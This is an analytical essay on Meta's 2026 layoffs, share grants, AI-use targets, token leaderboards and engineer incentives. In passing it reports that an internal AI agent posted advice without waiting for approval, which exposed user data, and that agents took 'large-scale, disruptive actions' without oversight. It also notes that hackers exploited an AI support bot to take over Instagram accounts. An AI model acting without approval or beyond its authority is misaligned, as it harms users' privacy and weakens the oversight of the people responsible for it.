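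Andrew Tulloch, the best-known person to leave in 2026, is not typical of the people Orosz wrote about. A co-founder of the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, he had joined Meta for a package reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over six years. Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* reports that he resigned less than a year later without giving a reason. Ynet's *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay* reports that some observers guessed he was going to Anthropic, which would suggest that pay had not decided his move.

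Tulloch's departure shows that even an enormous pay package may not keep someone if most of it is years away. It reveals little about the layoffs or the transfers, since Meta had not reassigned him to write exercises for a model. Ynet also reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and reportedly gave up his shares and options, so Meta was not the only company to lose someone who stood to receive a lot of money by staying.

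In June Nikita Bier, the head of product at X, publicly offered jobs to "neglected" Meta employees and promised to match or exceed their snack budgets, according to Free Press Journal's *X's Nikita Bier Poaches Distraught Meta 'Data Engineers', Offers Exceeding Snack Budgets* (2026). The offer was partly a joke at Meta's expense, and there is no report of how many people applied.

### Shares from the bad years

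Some engineers had a reason to leave that was unrelated to morale. Every year, Meta gives its employees additional grants of shares, called equity refreshers. It sets each grant in dollars and converts it into shares at that day's price. Orosz points out that the price was only about $200 in March 2022 and March 2023. It was $500 in March 2024, $580 in March 2025 and $540 in mid-August 2026.

An engineer granted $400,000 of stock in March 2023, at $200 a share, would have received 2,000 shares. If the grant vested over four years, as is common, the engineer would get 500 shares a year. Meta meant those shares to be worth $100,000 a year, but at $540 each they are worth $270,000.

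The last of those shares vest in early 2027. If Meta then grants the engineer another $400,000 in stock at $540 a share, they get 185 shares a year, worth $100,000. Their pay drops by $170,000 a year, even though the new grant is worth the same as the old one was when Meta made it. Meta would have to grant them $1.08 million to keep their pay from falling.

Employees receive a new grant every year, so most long-serving employees have several vesting at the same time, and the effect spreads over more than one year. The table shows this for an engineer who receives $400,000 in shares every March from 2022. It values all the shares at $540 and assumes a price of $600 for March 2026, the middle of that year's range.

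| Twelve months from | Shares that vest | Value at $540 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1,372 | $741,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,039 | $561,000 |
| March 2027 | 724 | $391,000 |

Orosz expects the drop at the end of 2026. But on a four-year schedule, the March 2022 grants ran out around March 2026, two months before the layoffs. Engineers like this one had therefore already lost almost a quarter of their income from shares when the transfers began. In June, the Free Press Journal listed reduced compensation among the company's recent troubles. Lower pay may be part of the reason some employees started looking for other jobs that spring.

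It also became cheaper for them to leave. An engineer with two years of shares granted at $200 still to vest would give up a lot of money by resigning, while one whose old grants have finished vesting would give up much less. Both changes would have increased resignations in 2026 and 2027 even without AI agents.

The fall in pay does not explain the two resignations that Orosz described in most detail. The infrastructure engineer counted high pay among the reasons to stay, and the drafted engineer was willing to take a pay cut. The fall is more likely to matter to unhappy employees who had so far stayed because they would lose too much money in shares by leaving.

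### Reasons to stay

Many employees presumably stayed because they liked their jobs. More than half of the answers in the Pulse survey were still favourable, and Meta remained one of the few places where engineers could work on products with billions of users.

Others could not leave easily. Orosz names employees on visas as one of the few groups with much reason besides money to stay. People on American work visas can move only to an employer willing to sponsor them, and those waiting for permanent residence may have to repeat part of the process. They also have little time to find a new sponsor if they lose a job, so joining a start-up that might fail is riskier for them than for their colleagues.

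The demand Orosz described was also limited to experienced engineers. Anthropic, OpenAI and the start-ups most wanted those who knew how to run AI infrastructure. Orosz offers no evidence of similar bidding for recruiters, designers or mid-level engineers, and thousands of people Meta had just laid off were looking for work too. Low morale is not enough to make employees resign if they have no good offer, so Meta could infer little about how they felt from a low attrition rate among them.

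One engineer had decided to quit and start a company, but managers persuaded them to stay until the end of the year by hinting at large refreshers, which could exceed $1 million for this engineer. This is the only case in Orosz's account where the prospect of more shares appears to have kept someone at Meta for more than a month. The promise may be less generous than it sounds, because the $1.08 million grant in the example above only kept the engineer there at the same pay.

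Ryan Nystrom, who builds AI products at the software company Notion, told his friends at Meta that "the handcuffs are an illusion" while inviting them to join him. But an engineer about to receive $1 million in shares has a real financial reason to stay until they arrive. If the shares vest over several years, the engineer will face the same choice again every few months.

In October Meta announced that it would create non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay employees, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). These would let Meta give out more stock without weakening Zuckerberg's control. They would also save cash, which was useful because its free cash flow was negative $2.12 billion in the third quarter. The announcement did not give the size of the refreshers, and no news of them seems to have emerged by early December. The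 engineers Orosz talked to expected more people to leave once their pay dropped, and some thought only unusually large refreshers could prevent it.

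## What engineers were rewarded for, and what happened to the work

Engineers who stayed at Meta still had to earn a good rating in the spring of 2026, while the company prepared to lay off a tenth of its staff. Managers had also begun to look at how much each engineer used AI. Engineers were changing far more code than a year earlier, but improvements for users had grown much less and serious incidents were more common. The rewards may not be the only cause, because Meta was also taking engineers off their teams and letting AI agents do more of the work, and either change could have had similar effects.

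### Ratings, quotas and bargaining

In Meta's performance review, the Performance Summary Cycle, about 10–15% of engineers from entry level to senior received the rating "Meets Most" each year, according to Orosz's *The Scoop #17* (2022). The rating meant that an engineer had met most expectations, but it served as a warning. Two in a row put an engineer on a performance improvement plan, a formal trial period that can end in dismissal.

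That summer Zuckerberg had talked of "turning up the heat", and some engineers feared that Meta would introduce forced ranking, in which a fixed share of people must get a low rating however well everyone works. Long-serving managers told Orosz they didn't expect it. But by June 2026 Orosz was reporting that managers received quotas for the share of staff in each rating. He doesn't say how large the quotas were or when they began.

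Under a quota, an engineer's rating depends on how everyone else did. If 15 people in a group of 100 must get a low rating, 15 will get one even in a year when all 100 improve. Managers therefore have to bargain, and Orosz describes them "fighting" over their employees' pay, partly by criticizing the records of engineers on other teams so that their own rank higher.

Numbers help in such an argument because a manager who has never worked with an engineer can hardly dispute that she wrote twice as much code as a colleague, but can't confirm that she talked someone out of a bad design. Before AI, managers cited business impact, the number of code reviews and lines of code. Orosz writes that after a few years, engineers learn it is safest to beat their peers on every number.

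The economist Edward Lazear described a problem with such systems in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989). When pay depends on rank, employees can lose standing by helping colleagues and gain it by undermining them. He concluded that a company that needs its employees to cooperate should keep pay gaps between them fairly small. Meta widened those gaps in January 2026, when it changed its review system to offer the highest performers bonuses of 200% or more, according to Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*.

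### Targets and tokens

Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" the following year. Business Insider reported in March, citing internal documents, that several parts of the company had turned this into targets. In the organisation responsible for Meta's creative tools, the target was for 65% of engineers to write more than 75% of their committed code (code saved to a project) with AI in the first half of 2026, according to The Week (2026).

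Other targets were looser. Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* reports that one was for 80% of mid-level to senior engineers to adopt AI tools, with no set share of code. The Scalable Machine Learning organisation had a goal of 50–80% AI-assisted code by February, but a senior engineering manager there noted, "We are not tracking this via metrics." People Matters describes the targets as part of a broader push to build AI into everyday engineering work. Because they varied between teams and Meta did not measure all of them, most engineers were probably strongly encouraged to meet them, but few were required to.

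Tokens, the units of text used to measure and bill language model use, were easier to compare. One employee built a leaderboard, named Claudeonomics after Anthropic's Claude models, that ranked the 250 heaviest users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". The Information broke the story on 6 April, reporting that staff had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Orosz puts the figure at 60.2 trillion. That is an average of about 25 million tokens a day for each of the nearly 79,000 people Meta employed at the start of the year.

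A token is roughly four characters, so 25 million tokens would fill some 200 novels. Nobody reads or writes that much, and a large part of the total probably came from agents that reread long stretches of code at every step, since each rereading normally counts again. Usage also varied enormously between people. The top user used 281 billion tokens in the 30 days, nearly 370 times the average, and Munis puts the cost at more than $1.4 million.

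Orosz calculated that all 60.2 trillion tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, but thought Meta's discount might reduce this to somewhere above $100 million. At the $5 per million tokens that Munis used for the top user, the total would be about $300 million.

Some of this was waste. Engineers told Orosz in April that many colleagues were running an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and that people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. Employees could see one another's prompts, so the engineers were not just guessing. Bosworth, however, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive", and that this should continue with "no limit".

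The employee who had built the leaderboard took it down on 8 April, two days after the press found out about it. Meta said it had not asked the employee to do so. The company kept an official dashboard for software engineers. Later that month, when Meta confirmed the layoffs, engineers learned that managers would look at token counts in performance reviews. Orosz reports that engineers used AI tools just to raise their counts, because they feared a low count would mark them as underperformers and get them dismissed.

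He tells this story together with the 60.2 trillion figure, but the dates don't fit. The figure covers 30 days that ended before the leaderboard closed, and the leaderboard closed more than two weeks before Meta confirmed the layoffs. During those 30 days, engineers were competing for status and knew that Meta expected them to use AI. They had been reading since 13 March that large cuts might be coming, but they had not yet heard that token counts would matter in reviews. Meta has not published a count for the later weeks, when engineers had the most reason to inflate it.

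Quotas would have made the pressure worse. If every engineer doubled their token use, the ranking would stay the same and nobody would be safer, but anyone who refused to join in would fall to the bottom. It is unknown whether Meta laid off anyone for using too few tokens. Engineers deciding in April how to spend the next four weeks did not know either, so running an agent overnight was an easy precaution.

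On 9 June, three weeks after the layoffs, Meta told staff in a memo that it would limit their token use because the cost had reached billions of dollars, The Information reported. About two months earlier, engineers had feared that they were using too little AI.

### What happens to the parts nobody counts

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) gives the classic explanation of why such rewards go wrong. Most jobs consist of several tasks, and an employer can measure some of them much better than others. Rewarding the measurable tasks makes people work harder on them, but they take some of that extra effort from the rest of the job.

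In a simple version of their model, an engineer spends *t*₁ hours writing code and *t*₂ hours reviewing other people's. An hour of either is equally tiring, so the strain, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total. The employer pays *a*₁ for an hour of writing and *a*₂ for an hour of reviewing, and the engineer will do both only if *a*₁ and *a*₂ are equal. If the employer can't measure good reviewing, *a*₂ is zero, and even a small reward for writing code will lead the engineer to spend all their time on it.

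The employer can avoid this by setting *a*₁ to zero as well. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat salary, because work only becomes unpleasant after they have done a good deal of it. An engineer with no bonus for either task has no reason to prefer one, and so will split the time however the team needs. A flat salary can therefore get better results than a bonus when important parts of a job can't be measured.

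Real engineers also have professional pride, so their effort would probably shift rather than collapse. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, the economists Fuhai Hong, Tanjim Hossain, John List and Migiwa Tanaka ran an experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories, who could earn a bonus for producing more. Workers who otherwise received a flat wage produced much more, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Those already on piece rates produced only slightly more, with no loss of quality. Meta's engineers are salaried, so they are closer to the flat-wage workers, though a performance rating covers more than a bonus tied to a single number.

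Code review is the clearest example at Meta. Another engineer traditionally reads each change before it goes live, looking for mistakes and for consequences the author missed. Managers could count reviews, but a careful review would count the same as a quick glance and approval. Mentoring has no such count. An engineer who spends an afternoon teaching a junior colleague improves the colleague's numbers, and under a quota that can hurt the engineer's own rating. Reliability work is even harder to get credit for, because prevented outages don't appear in anyone's record.

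Holmström and Milgrom's theory fits token counts less well because it depends on tasks competing for the same hours. An agent can waste tokens all night while the engineer sleeps, which costs Meta money but leaves the engineer's day free for reviewing.

An agent's output becomes a problem when it is code that somebody has to check. By June, code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure were up 220% on the year, to 3.2 times as many. If engineers had spent the same total time on reviews as before, a reviewer who used to spend half an hour on a change would have had about nine minutes. Teams could cope by letting AI review the code as well, and according to Orosz many did.

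In Orosz's reading, engineers could be fired for writing code by hand but not for failing to review code properly, even if that failure caused an outage. This was not a written policy, but it fairly describes what a frightened engineer might have believed, and that belief would have changed their behaviour.

### More code, more incidents

Bosworth published the 220% figure in an internal post in June. In the same post, he reported that changes that reached users as new or upgraded features had risen 36%, according to The Next Web's account of the Reuters investigation. Major technical and security incidents had risen 40% from the previous year, and the time employees spent responding to them had risen 70%. Meta declined to comment on the data.

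The first two numbers describe different kinds of work, so they don't show that only about a sixth of the additional code was useful. The 220% covers internal platforms and infrastructure, where a change may make a database cheaper to run or a tool faster without users noticing. The 36% covers changes that users could see. The summaries also differ on what the 36% counts. The Next Web and Politis describe changes that reached users, while TechSpot describes features, and one feature can require dozens of changes. AI agents may also split work into more and smaller changes, and some infrastructure work done in spring may lead to features only later in the year.

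A 36% rise in a year is also a respectable result. In January, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, according to an article reposted on longform.social. The two figures are not directly comparable, but neither is evidence that AI was useless to Meta's engineers.

The gain was small only beside what executives had been planning. If a team loses 60% of its people, each of those left has to produce two and a half times as much to keep the team's output level. Suppose that AI raised everyone's output by 36%. The team would then produce 54% of what it used to. With a gain of 220%, it would produce 128%. An executive who judged the 60% scenarios by the volume of code could have thought them comfortable, while one who judged by what reached users would have expected output to fall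 by almost half. (The calculation treats the company's total gains as gains per person, which is only roughly right.)

The incident figures also change depending on what one compares them with.

| Measure | Change on the year | Per code change to internal platforms | Per change reaching users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major incidents | +40% | −56% | +3% |
| Time spent on them | +70% | −47% | +25% |

Incidents rose slightly relative to the number of changes that reached users. The middle column shows a much lower rate of incidents per change, which would be convincing evidence that changes had become safer with the agents if the additional changes were real work. If many of them were padding, they would lower the rate without making anything safer.

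The time spent on each incident rose by about 21%, regardless of the denominator used. The incidents may have been worse, or the people handling them may have known the systems less well. Both are plausible, because engineers who knew those systems had left for the Applied AI unit, and a system full of code that no human wrote is harder to repair quickly.

Timing helps a little in separating the causes. Infrastructure teams posted about "reliability warning signs" in March, before the heaviest transfers began. In the same month, too early for understaffing from the May layoffs to be the cause, an AI agent answered a technical question on an internal forum without waiting for approval, and an engineer followed its wrong advice. For almost two hours afterwards, engineers had access to a large amount of user and company data that they had no right to see, according to Information Age. Meta responded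 that engineers should maintain a healthy scepticism towards agents.

An April post warned that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". This suggests that the agents were at fault, but the rewards also discouraged engineers from doing oversight. In mid-April, engineers told Orosz that carelessness had caused some outages, and that the person responsible for the code had apparently cared more about producing a lot of it than about the product. So there is some evidence of both faulty agents and bad incentives before the teams shrank. From late April, faulty agents, bad incentives and smaller teams were all present.

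Meta could probably separate them. It knows which teams lost engineers, so it could compare their incidents with those of teams that didn't. It could also compare AI-written changes that a person reviewed with those that only another AI reviewed. It has not published either comparison. Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* notes that the company hasn't disclosed how it measures the quality and security of AI-assisted code.

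Meta did, however, work on code quality. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write tests on the fly to catch bugs before a change goes live. By October the company had been publishing work on this for a year, so it had started before most of the trouble. Automatic tests are a sensible response to a surge in code because the number of tests grows with the amount of code, while the number of human reviewers does not. They help less when the code does what its author intended but the intention was wrong.

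### The Instagram takeovers

At the end of May, hackers exploited Meta's new AI customer-support bot to take over a number of Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House page. Orosz dates the breach to 30 May, ten days after the layoffs, and says Meta had fixed it by Monday 1 June, but summaries of the Reuters investigation place it in June. Orosz calls it the most embarrassing outage in the company's history, and in his later article he counts it among the outcomes of the layoffs and transfers.

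It is well established that hackers used the support bot to carry out the breach, but much less clear why Meta released a bot with such a flaw. People inside the company told Orosz that code written and reviewed by AI was partly to blame, as was the loss of security staff. According to Orosz, Instagram's trust and safety team had lost around half its staff, including some of its most senior people, to the layoffs and to AI training work, and was too disorganised to monitor for breaches as it normally would.

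If that is right, understaffing at least made the breach last longer. Meta seems to have noticed it only when users complained on social media, and a full team might have noticed sooner. But this does not explain how the flaw got there. Orosz writes only that the change responsible "looked like" one of the many that had gone through in the previous two months with no human input. He does not claim to have seen a record of who wrote and approved it.

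The flaw may have had other causes. Someone at Meta decided how much power over accounts to give a support bot, and even a well-staffed team with careful human reviewers can get that decision wrong. The flaw may also predate the transfers. Meta could settle the matter by publishing an explanation of what went wrong, as it did after its seven-hour outage in 2021, but it had not done so by mid-June.

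Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, announced on 2 June that he was leaving. Orosz suspects that the timing was no coincidence and that Rosen may have warned against weakening the security teams and been ignored. He presents this as a guess and offers no evidence beyond the dates, and senior executives often negotiate their departures for weeks before announcing them.

The takeovers are therefore a poor test of the multitask argument. A badly designed bot could explain them just as well as engineers who stopped reviewing code because nobody rewarded it. The rise in incidents across the company is better evidence that something had gone wrong, because it doesn't depend on what caused the problems of a single weekend.

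### Fewer people on call

Engineers on a team usually take week-long turns being on call for incidents, including at night and at weekends, so those on smaller teams are on call more often. In his article about the 60% scenarios, Orosz argues that a healthy rota needs at least six engineers.

| Engineers in the rota | Weeks on call per person per year |
|---|---|
| 6 | About 9 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 3 | About 17 |
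| 2 | 26 |

Each of Ime Archibong's pilot pods had only two or three engineers. If a pod looked after its own systems, each engineer could have been on call for a third to half of the year.

The time teams spent on incidents also rose by 70% across Meta. If a team shrinks from six engineers to three while its incident time rises by that much, each engineer spends 3.4 times as long on incidents as before. That leaves little time for careful reviewing or preventing the next incident, even if nobody rewards engineers for doing something else. Understaffing and bad incentives are therefore hard to tell apart from the outside, since both lead to the same neglected work.

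Pods can share an on-call rota. A unit head with 30 to 50 people could put enough engineers on it that each would be on call only a few weeks a year. But then the engineer who answers an alarm at three in the morning may never have seen the failing system, so incidents would last longer.

Orosz lists other problems with very small teams. They lose knowledge when the few people who have it leave, engineers learn less because they have fewer colleagues to learn from, and nobody has the spare time that often leads to new ideas. He grants that a small team of very experienced people can work better than a large one because it decides faster and needs less coordination. A team of four has six pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, while a team of 15 has 105. He objects mostly to how quickly Meta shrank its teams. Start-ups with tiny teams usually grew with few people and built systems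 to match, whereas Meta's engineers had to keep running systems designed for much larger teams after half their colleagues had gone.

### How layoffs change the output of those who stay

Even with sensible rewards and enough people, the remaining staff might have worked less after 20 May simply because of how Meta had treated their colleagues. This effect is almost impossible to measure in an ordinary company, because layoffs also bring new workloads, new managers and fear of the next round. To avoid these complications, Matthias Heinz and four colleagues ran their own call centre as a field experiment, described in *Measuring the Indirect Effects of Adverse Employer Behaviour on Worker Productivity* (2020).

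In one experiment, researchers hired people for two shifts and laid off some workers in one group before the second. The workers in that group who kept their jobs were then 12% less productive than those in two comparison groups, which worked both shifts without layoffs.

The job was due to end after the second shift, so fear for their future at the company can hardly explain why the workers did less. Heinz and his colleagues also found some evidence that the workers had not changed their minds about the job or management's competence. They seem to have worked less because they thought the employer had been unfair. The researchers asked professional human-resources managers to predict how workers would react, and their answers supported this interpretation.

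A 12% loss of output among the 67,500 people who remained at Meta would equal the work of 8,100 people, about as many as the company had laid off. The loss at Meta could be smaller than in the experiment, because the call-centre workers had one shift left and nothing to lose by slowing down, whereas Meta's engineers have ratings to protect and unvested shares. The experiment also lasted only two shifts, and resentment may fade over months. But Meta's employees had at least as much reason as the call-centre workers to feel that the layoffs were unfair, since the company was making record profits.

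The threat of a layoff can have a different effect from the layoff itself. Tahira Probst, an organisational psychologist, tested the threat in *Layoffs and Tradeoffs* (2002), with students who worked in a simulated company. The students she threatened with layoffs produced more than a comparison group, but their work was worse and they broke more safety rules. They concentrated on what seemed most likely to save their jobs.

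Probst's result closely resembles what happened at Meta in the spring of 2026, when code output surged and incidents rose, though nobody asked the students to use AI and the job they could lose was simulated. Together the two experiments suggest that the volume of work at Meta should have risen in the weeks before 20 May, when engineers could still hope to influence who stayed, and that effort should have fallen afterwards. Bosworth's figures compare 2026 with the previous year, so they are too coarse to show such a change. A monthly count of code changes, which Meta must have, would show whether it happened.

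## Whether Meta's culture became mercenary

Orosz's description of Meta's culture as "mercenary" is a claim about why people work there, which is harder to observe than how much code they write. Meta has published nothing about its employees' motives, so much of his argument rests on what one would expect people in their position to do.

### The argument and its evidence

Orosz raised the idea in *Meta’s self-inflicted resignation-wave*, and he developed it after the Reuters investigation in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*. Put together, the two articles argue as follows:

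- Employees believe that Meta may lay them off whenever AI becomes good enough to replace them.
- They cannot influence who ends up on the list.
- They therefore make as much money as they can while they wait.
- People who want a mission, or who have better offers, leave.
- Companies whose staff believe in their mission then out-execute the one that is left.

Some employees did expect to lose their jobs eventually. The infrastructure engineer who resigned was sure there would be another round of layoffs in 2027, and Zuckerberg's remark that agents were only delayed gave others a reason to agree. Orosz goes further and writes that "everyone knows" it, but no published survey result covers job security at Meta. He also relies partly on a hypothetical case. He describes a company where people are safe only until the next model release in a passage about what would happen if Meta laid off 20–40%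 of its workforce, which it never did.

The evidence is mixed on whether employees had any influence over keeping their jobs. Engineers who ran AI agents to raise their token counts evidently thought they had some, or at least that it was worth trying. Meta also promised to spare those who joined the Applied AI unit, so a person's place in the company affected their risk. But doing the job well did not reliably protect people. Berger (2025), in *Laid-off Meta employees blast Zuckerberg*, collected complaints from people who said Meta had cut them as "low performers" in February 2025 after years of ratings above expectations. Employees probably had a little influence but could not tell how much.

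Employees who expect to lose their jobs might try to maximise their pay, but they might equally learn skills that other employers want, or coast. A short horizon does mean that work whose benefits come much later stops making sense. Suppose an engineer can spend 100 hours learning an old internal system, which will then save ten hours a month. The engineer can expect to save 240 hours if they plan to stay for two years, but only 80 if they expect to be gone in eight months, which is less than the time spent learning. Meta would therefore lose expertise even if nobody became greedier or lazier.

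Orosz's claim that people with good offers left is his best supported, since Meta began paying some of them to stay. It is much less clear whether those who left did so for a mission. Those who joined Anthropic may have believed in its work, but its shares were also about to become easy to sell.

His two claims about who remains are also in tension. He writes that people increasingly stay for the money, but also that the workforce could fill up with people whom other companies don't want. People with no other offer can't go to whoever pays most, as mercenaries do, so Meta would need a different remedy for them. Shares might keep the engineers with offers, while the others will stay anyway and may need a reason to care.

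The claim that mercenary companies get out-executed is mostly conjecture. Orosz's main example of out-execution is Facebook beating Myspace, which in 2008 was the larger social network and had about 800 employees, twice as many as Facebook. But he attributes Myspace's loss to buggy products and a lack of focus, and does not suggest that its staff were motivated mainly by money.

*Organizational Blueprints for Success in High-Tech Start-Ups* (James Baron and Michael Hannan, 2002) offers better evidence, from a study of nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. The researchers asked founders whether they had expected affection for the company, interesting work or money to keep employees there. Companies built on affection were the least likely to fail and the quickest to go public, while those built on money and close supervision fared much worse. But after going public, companies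 that had relied on star employees and interesting work gained value faster than those built on affection.

Meta went public in 2012, so its survival as a start-up is no longer in question. *Labor Pains* (2001), a companion study with Diane Burton, is more relevant because it covers companies that changed their model. Those companies lost more employees, and the departures hurt their later performance. That would be a warning for Meta whatever its employees' motives, though Meta, unlike a start-up, can't lose a large part of its knowledge when three or four people leave.

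### Missionaries and mercenaries

Silicon Valley's contrast between mercenaries and missionaries is usually traced to John Doerr, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. The earliest published version appears to be *Mercenaries vs. Missionaries*, Knowledge at Wharton's April 2000 report of a talk he gave at the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Technology shares had begun to collapse the month before. Doerr was talking about the founders of internet companies, and he described mercenaries as opportunists who sprinted, watched their competitors and wanted to get rich. Missionaries planned for a marathon, thought about customers and wanted to do something meaningful, though they also cared about money.

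Doerr's mercenaries were, if anything, frantic rather than idle. Marty Cagan, who advises companies on product development, later popularised the contrast between mercenaries and missionaries as a description of employees. In his version, mercenaries build whatever management tells them to, while missionaries care about solving the customer's problem.

In mid-2025, after Meta had hired several OpenAI researchers with enormous pay packages, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff in a memo that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", WIRED reported. He also predicted that Meta's approach would lead to deep cultural problems. Altman had an obvious interest in persuading his remaining researchers of this.

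Altman used "mercenaries" to mean people who joined Meta for the money, but Orosz applied the word to people who already worked there, some of whom had presumably joined for other reasons. If Orosz is right, Meta changed its employees' reasons for working there.

### Pay, attachment and effort

People use "mercenary" to mean a combination of high pay, weak attachment to the employer and low effort, but these need not occur together.

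Meta pays well, but that can't explain a change in 2026, because it also paid well when morale was good. Attachment to the company did weaken, at least among the engineers Orosz talked to. Some would leave for lower pay, and others were waiting for their next shares. The fall in the staff survey also suggests weaker attachment, though people can be unhappy with an employer and still feel attached to it.

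The claim that people put in little effort is the least certain. The infrastructure engineer wrote to Orosz that there was "almost zero productivity across teams" and described a "doom loop", in which low morale leaves highly paid people unmotivated and the organisation slows down. Yet changes to Meta's internal code had more than tripled in a year. AI agents wrote much of that code, so the increase is a poor measure of how hard people tried, but it would be surprising if teams had nearly stopped working.

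The doom loop is also nearly the opposite of a mercenary culture in Doerr's sense, because a mercenary works hard for a bonus, whereas an engineer in the doom loop has stopped trying and collects a salary while waiting for severance. Meta could have both kinds of people, and its pay system would affect them differently.

### Does money displace other motives?

Psychologists and economists have studied for decades whether paying people for something makes them less willing to do it for other reasons. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) by giving 160 Israeli students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who were paid nothing for correct answers got 28 right on average. Those who earned a tiny sum per correct answer, a tenth of a shekel, got 23. Those who earned a whole shekel got nearly 35, and tripling that reward made no further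 difference.

A small payment did harm, but a substantial one more than made up for it. Meta pays well, so this experiment gives little reason to think that high salaries alone made engineers lazy.

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the same economists, is more worrying for Meta. They had several day-care centres in Haifa fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting now felt they were buying a service. When the centres dropped the fine, lateness stayed high.

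Retention grants could have a similar effect on loyalty. While Meta didn't negotiate with people who resigned, leaving was a personal decision about work, colleagues and pay. Once it offered shares to those who resigned, staying became something to bargain over. If the analogy holds, engineers would keep bargaining after the grants ended. But choosing a career is different from deciding whether to pay a fine, and engineers in Silicon Valley already bargained with employers before August 2026.

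In the longest field study, *Multiple Types of Motives Don't Multiply the Motivation of West Point Cadets* (2014), Amy Wrzesniewski, Barry Schwartz and colleagues followed more than 10,000 cadets at the American military academy. Those who had entered because they wanted to be officers were more likely to become officers, serve longer than required and earn early promotion. The advantage was smaller among cadets who also had strong outside motives, such as getting a better job later.

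Nobody assigned the cadets' motives at random, so cadets with different motives may also have differed in other ways. The result still suggests that an engineer who likes the work and is also waiting for a large grant may be less committed than one who just likes the work. If so, persistence at Meta would decline slowly over years, which nobody could have seen by December 2026.

### Employment as an exchange of gifts

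The economist George Akerlof offered a different explanation in *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange* (1982). He started from a puzzle about young women who recorded customers' payments at a utility company. The company required 300 entries an hour, and they averaged 353, even though their pay didn't depend on the number. The company also didn't fire the slower workers, so each side gave the other more than it had to.

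Akerlof's answer was that the workers and the company were exchanging gifts. The workers gave effort beyond the minimum, and the company gave them higher pay than they could earn elsewhere and was lenient towards colleagues who struggled. Workers judge how generous a company is by what they are used to and by how it treats their friends. Meta's gift would have included the freedom to choose a team as well as the money, so it withdrew part of that gift when it took the freedom away, even though it kept paying the salary.

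Sebastian Kube, Michel André Maréchal and Clemens Puppe tested how unexpected pay cuts and raises affect effort in *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (2013). They hired people to catalogue books in a library for about six hours and led them to expect €15 an hour. On arrival, some learned they would get €10, and others €20. The workers paid €10 catalogued over 20% fewer books than those paid €15, while those paid €20 did not work significantly harder.

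Taking something away had a large effect and giving something extra had almost none, which suggests that an employer may struggle to buy back goodwill. But this was a single short job, and the workers had no reputation to protect.

Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas found a longer and more serious case in *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations* (2004). In 1994, Firestone demanded wage concessions at a tyre factory in Illinois, and a bitter strike followed. The factory produced unusually many defective tyres around the time of the demands, and again when returning strikers worked beside their replacements. The first peak is hard to blame on inexperienced replacements, because the company had not yet hired them.

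These theories make different predictions about Meta, mainly about work that the company does reward.

| If, at Meta, ... | Rewarded work | Help nobody rewards | Effect of a larger share grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| employees work only for money | Stays high | Falls | Keeps them until a rival pays more |
| money has displaced other motives | Stays high | Falls as more of the job has a price | Keeps some, but teaches all to bargain |
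| the company broke an exchange of gifts | Falls towards the minimum | Falls | Small, unless staff see it as generous |

Unrewarded help should fall under every explanation, so the neglected code reviews that engineers described to Orosz don't show which one is right. The infrastructure engineer's unmotivated colleagues and the engineer who was ready to take a pay cut to get away from training work both fit a broken exchange better than a mercenary culture. A grant that Meta offers only after someone resigns is hard to see as a gift, and all four engineers whose decisions are known left anyway.

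### The case against Orosz

For years, Meta had paid its engineers very well and ranked their performance strictly. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that he would cut about 5% of the workforce as low performers, and some of those affected felt that the label stayed with them as they looked for work. Berger reported that one spoke of having "the scarlet letter on our backs". An Amazon employee wrote on Blind that Meta was now only for young people with nothing to focus on but making money. Orosz made a similar accusation a year and a half later.

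If the culture was already mercenary in 2025, the events of 2026 did not make it so. But Meta's survey score was 74% after the 2025 cuts, so high pay and harsh ranking were compatible with fairly good morale. The forced transfers, the tracking and the size of the layoffs were new in 2026. One could fairly reply to Orosz that money had always been a large part of why people worked at Meta, and that employees lost their other reasons in 2026.

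The drafted engineer had decided to join Google for less pay before Google raised its offer, which counts against the idea that Meta's staff cared mostly about money. Orosz can answer that his claim concerns those who stay, and that this engineer left. That answer is sound, but it also shows how little he knows about the people who stayed. His articles describe only one person who remained mainly for shares, while the infrastructure engineer stayed an extra month because of a good manager.

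Most of his sources were senior engineers who had resigned, had offers or were looking for them. They know their teams well, and their departure matters more to Meta than most. They are less reliable on why their colleagues stay. Chip Heath showed in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships* (1999) that people tend to think others care more than they do about pay and less about things like learning new skills. An engineer who leaves for interesting work may easily conclude that everyone who stays is there for the money.

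No rival was obviously out-executing Meta's advertising business. Meta told investors that its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $60.8 billion, 28% more than a year earlier, and that time spent on Instagram grew by more than 10%. Operating income fell by 8%, but it would have risen by 9% without severance and legal charges. In the third quarter revenue rose by 26%, although operating income fell by 37%.

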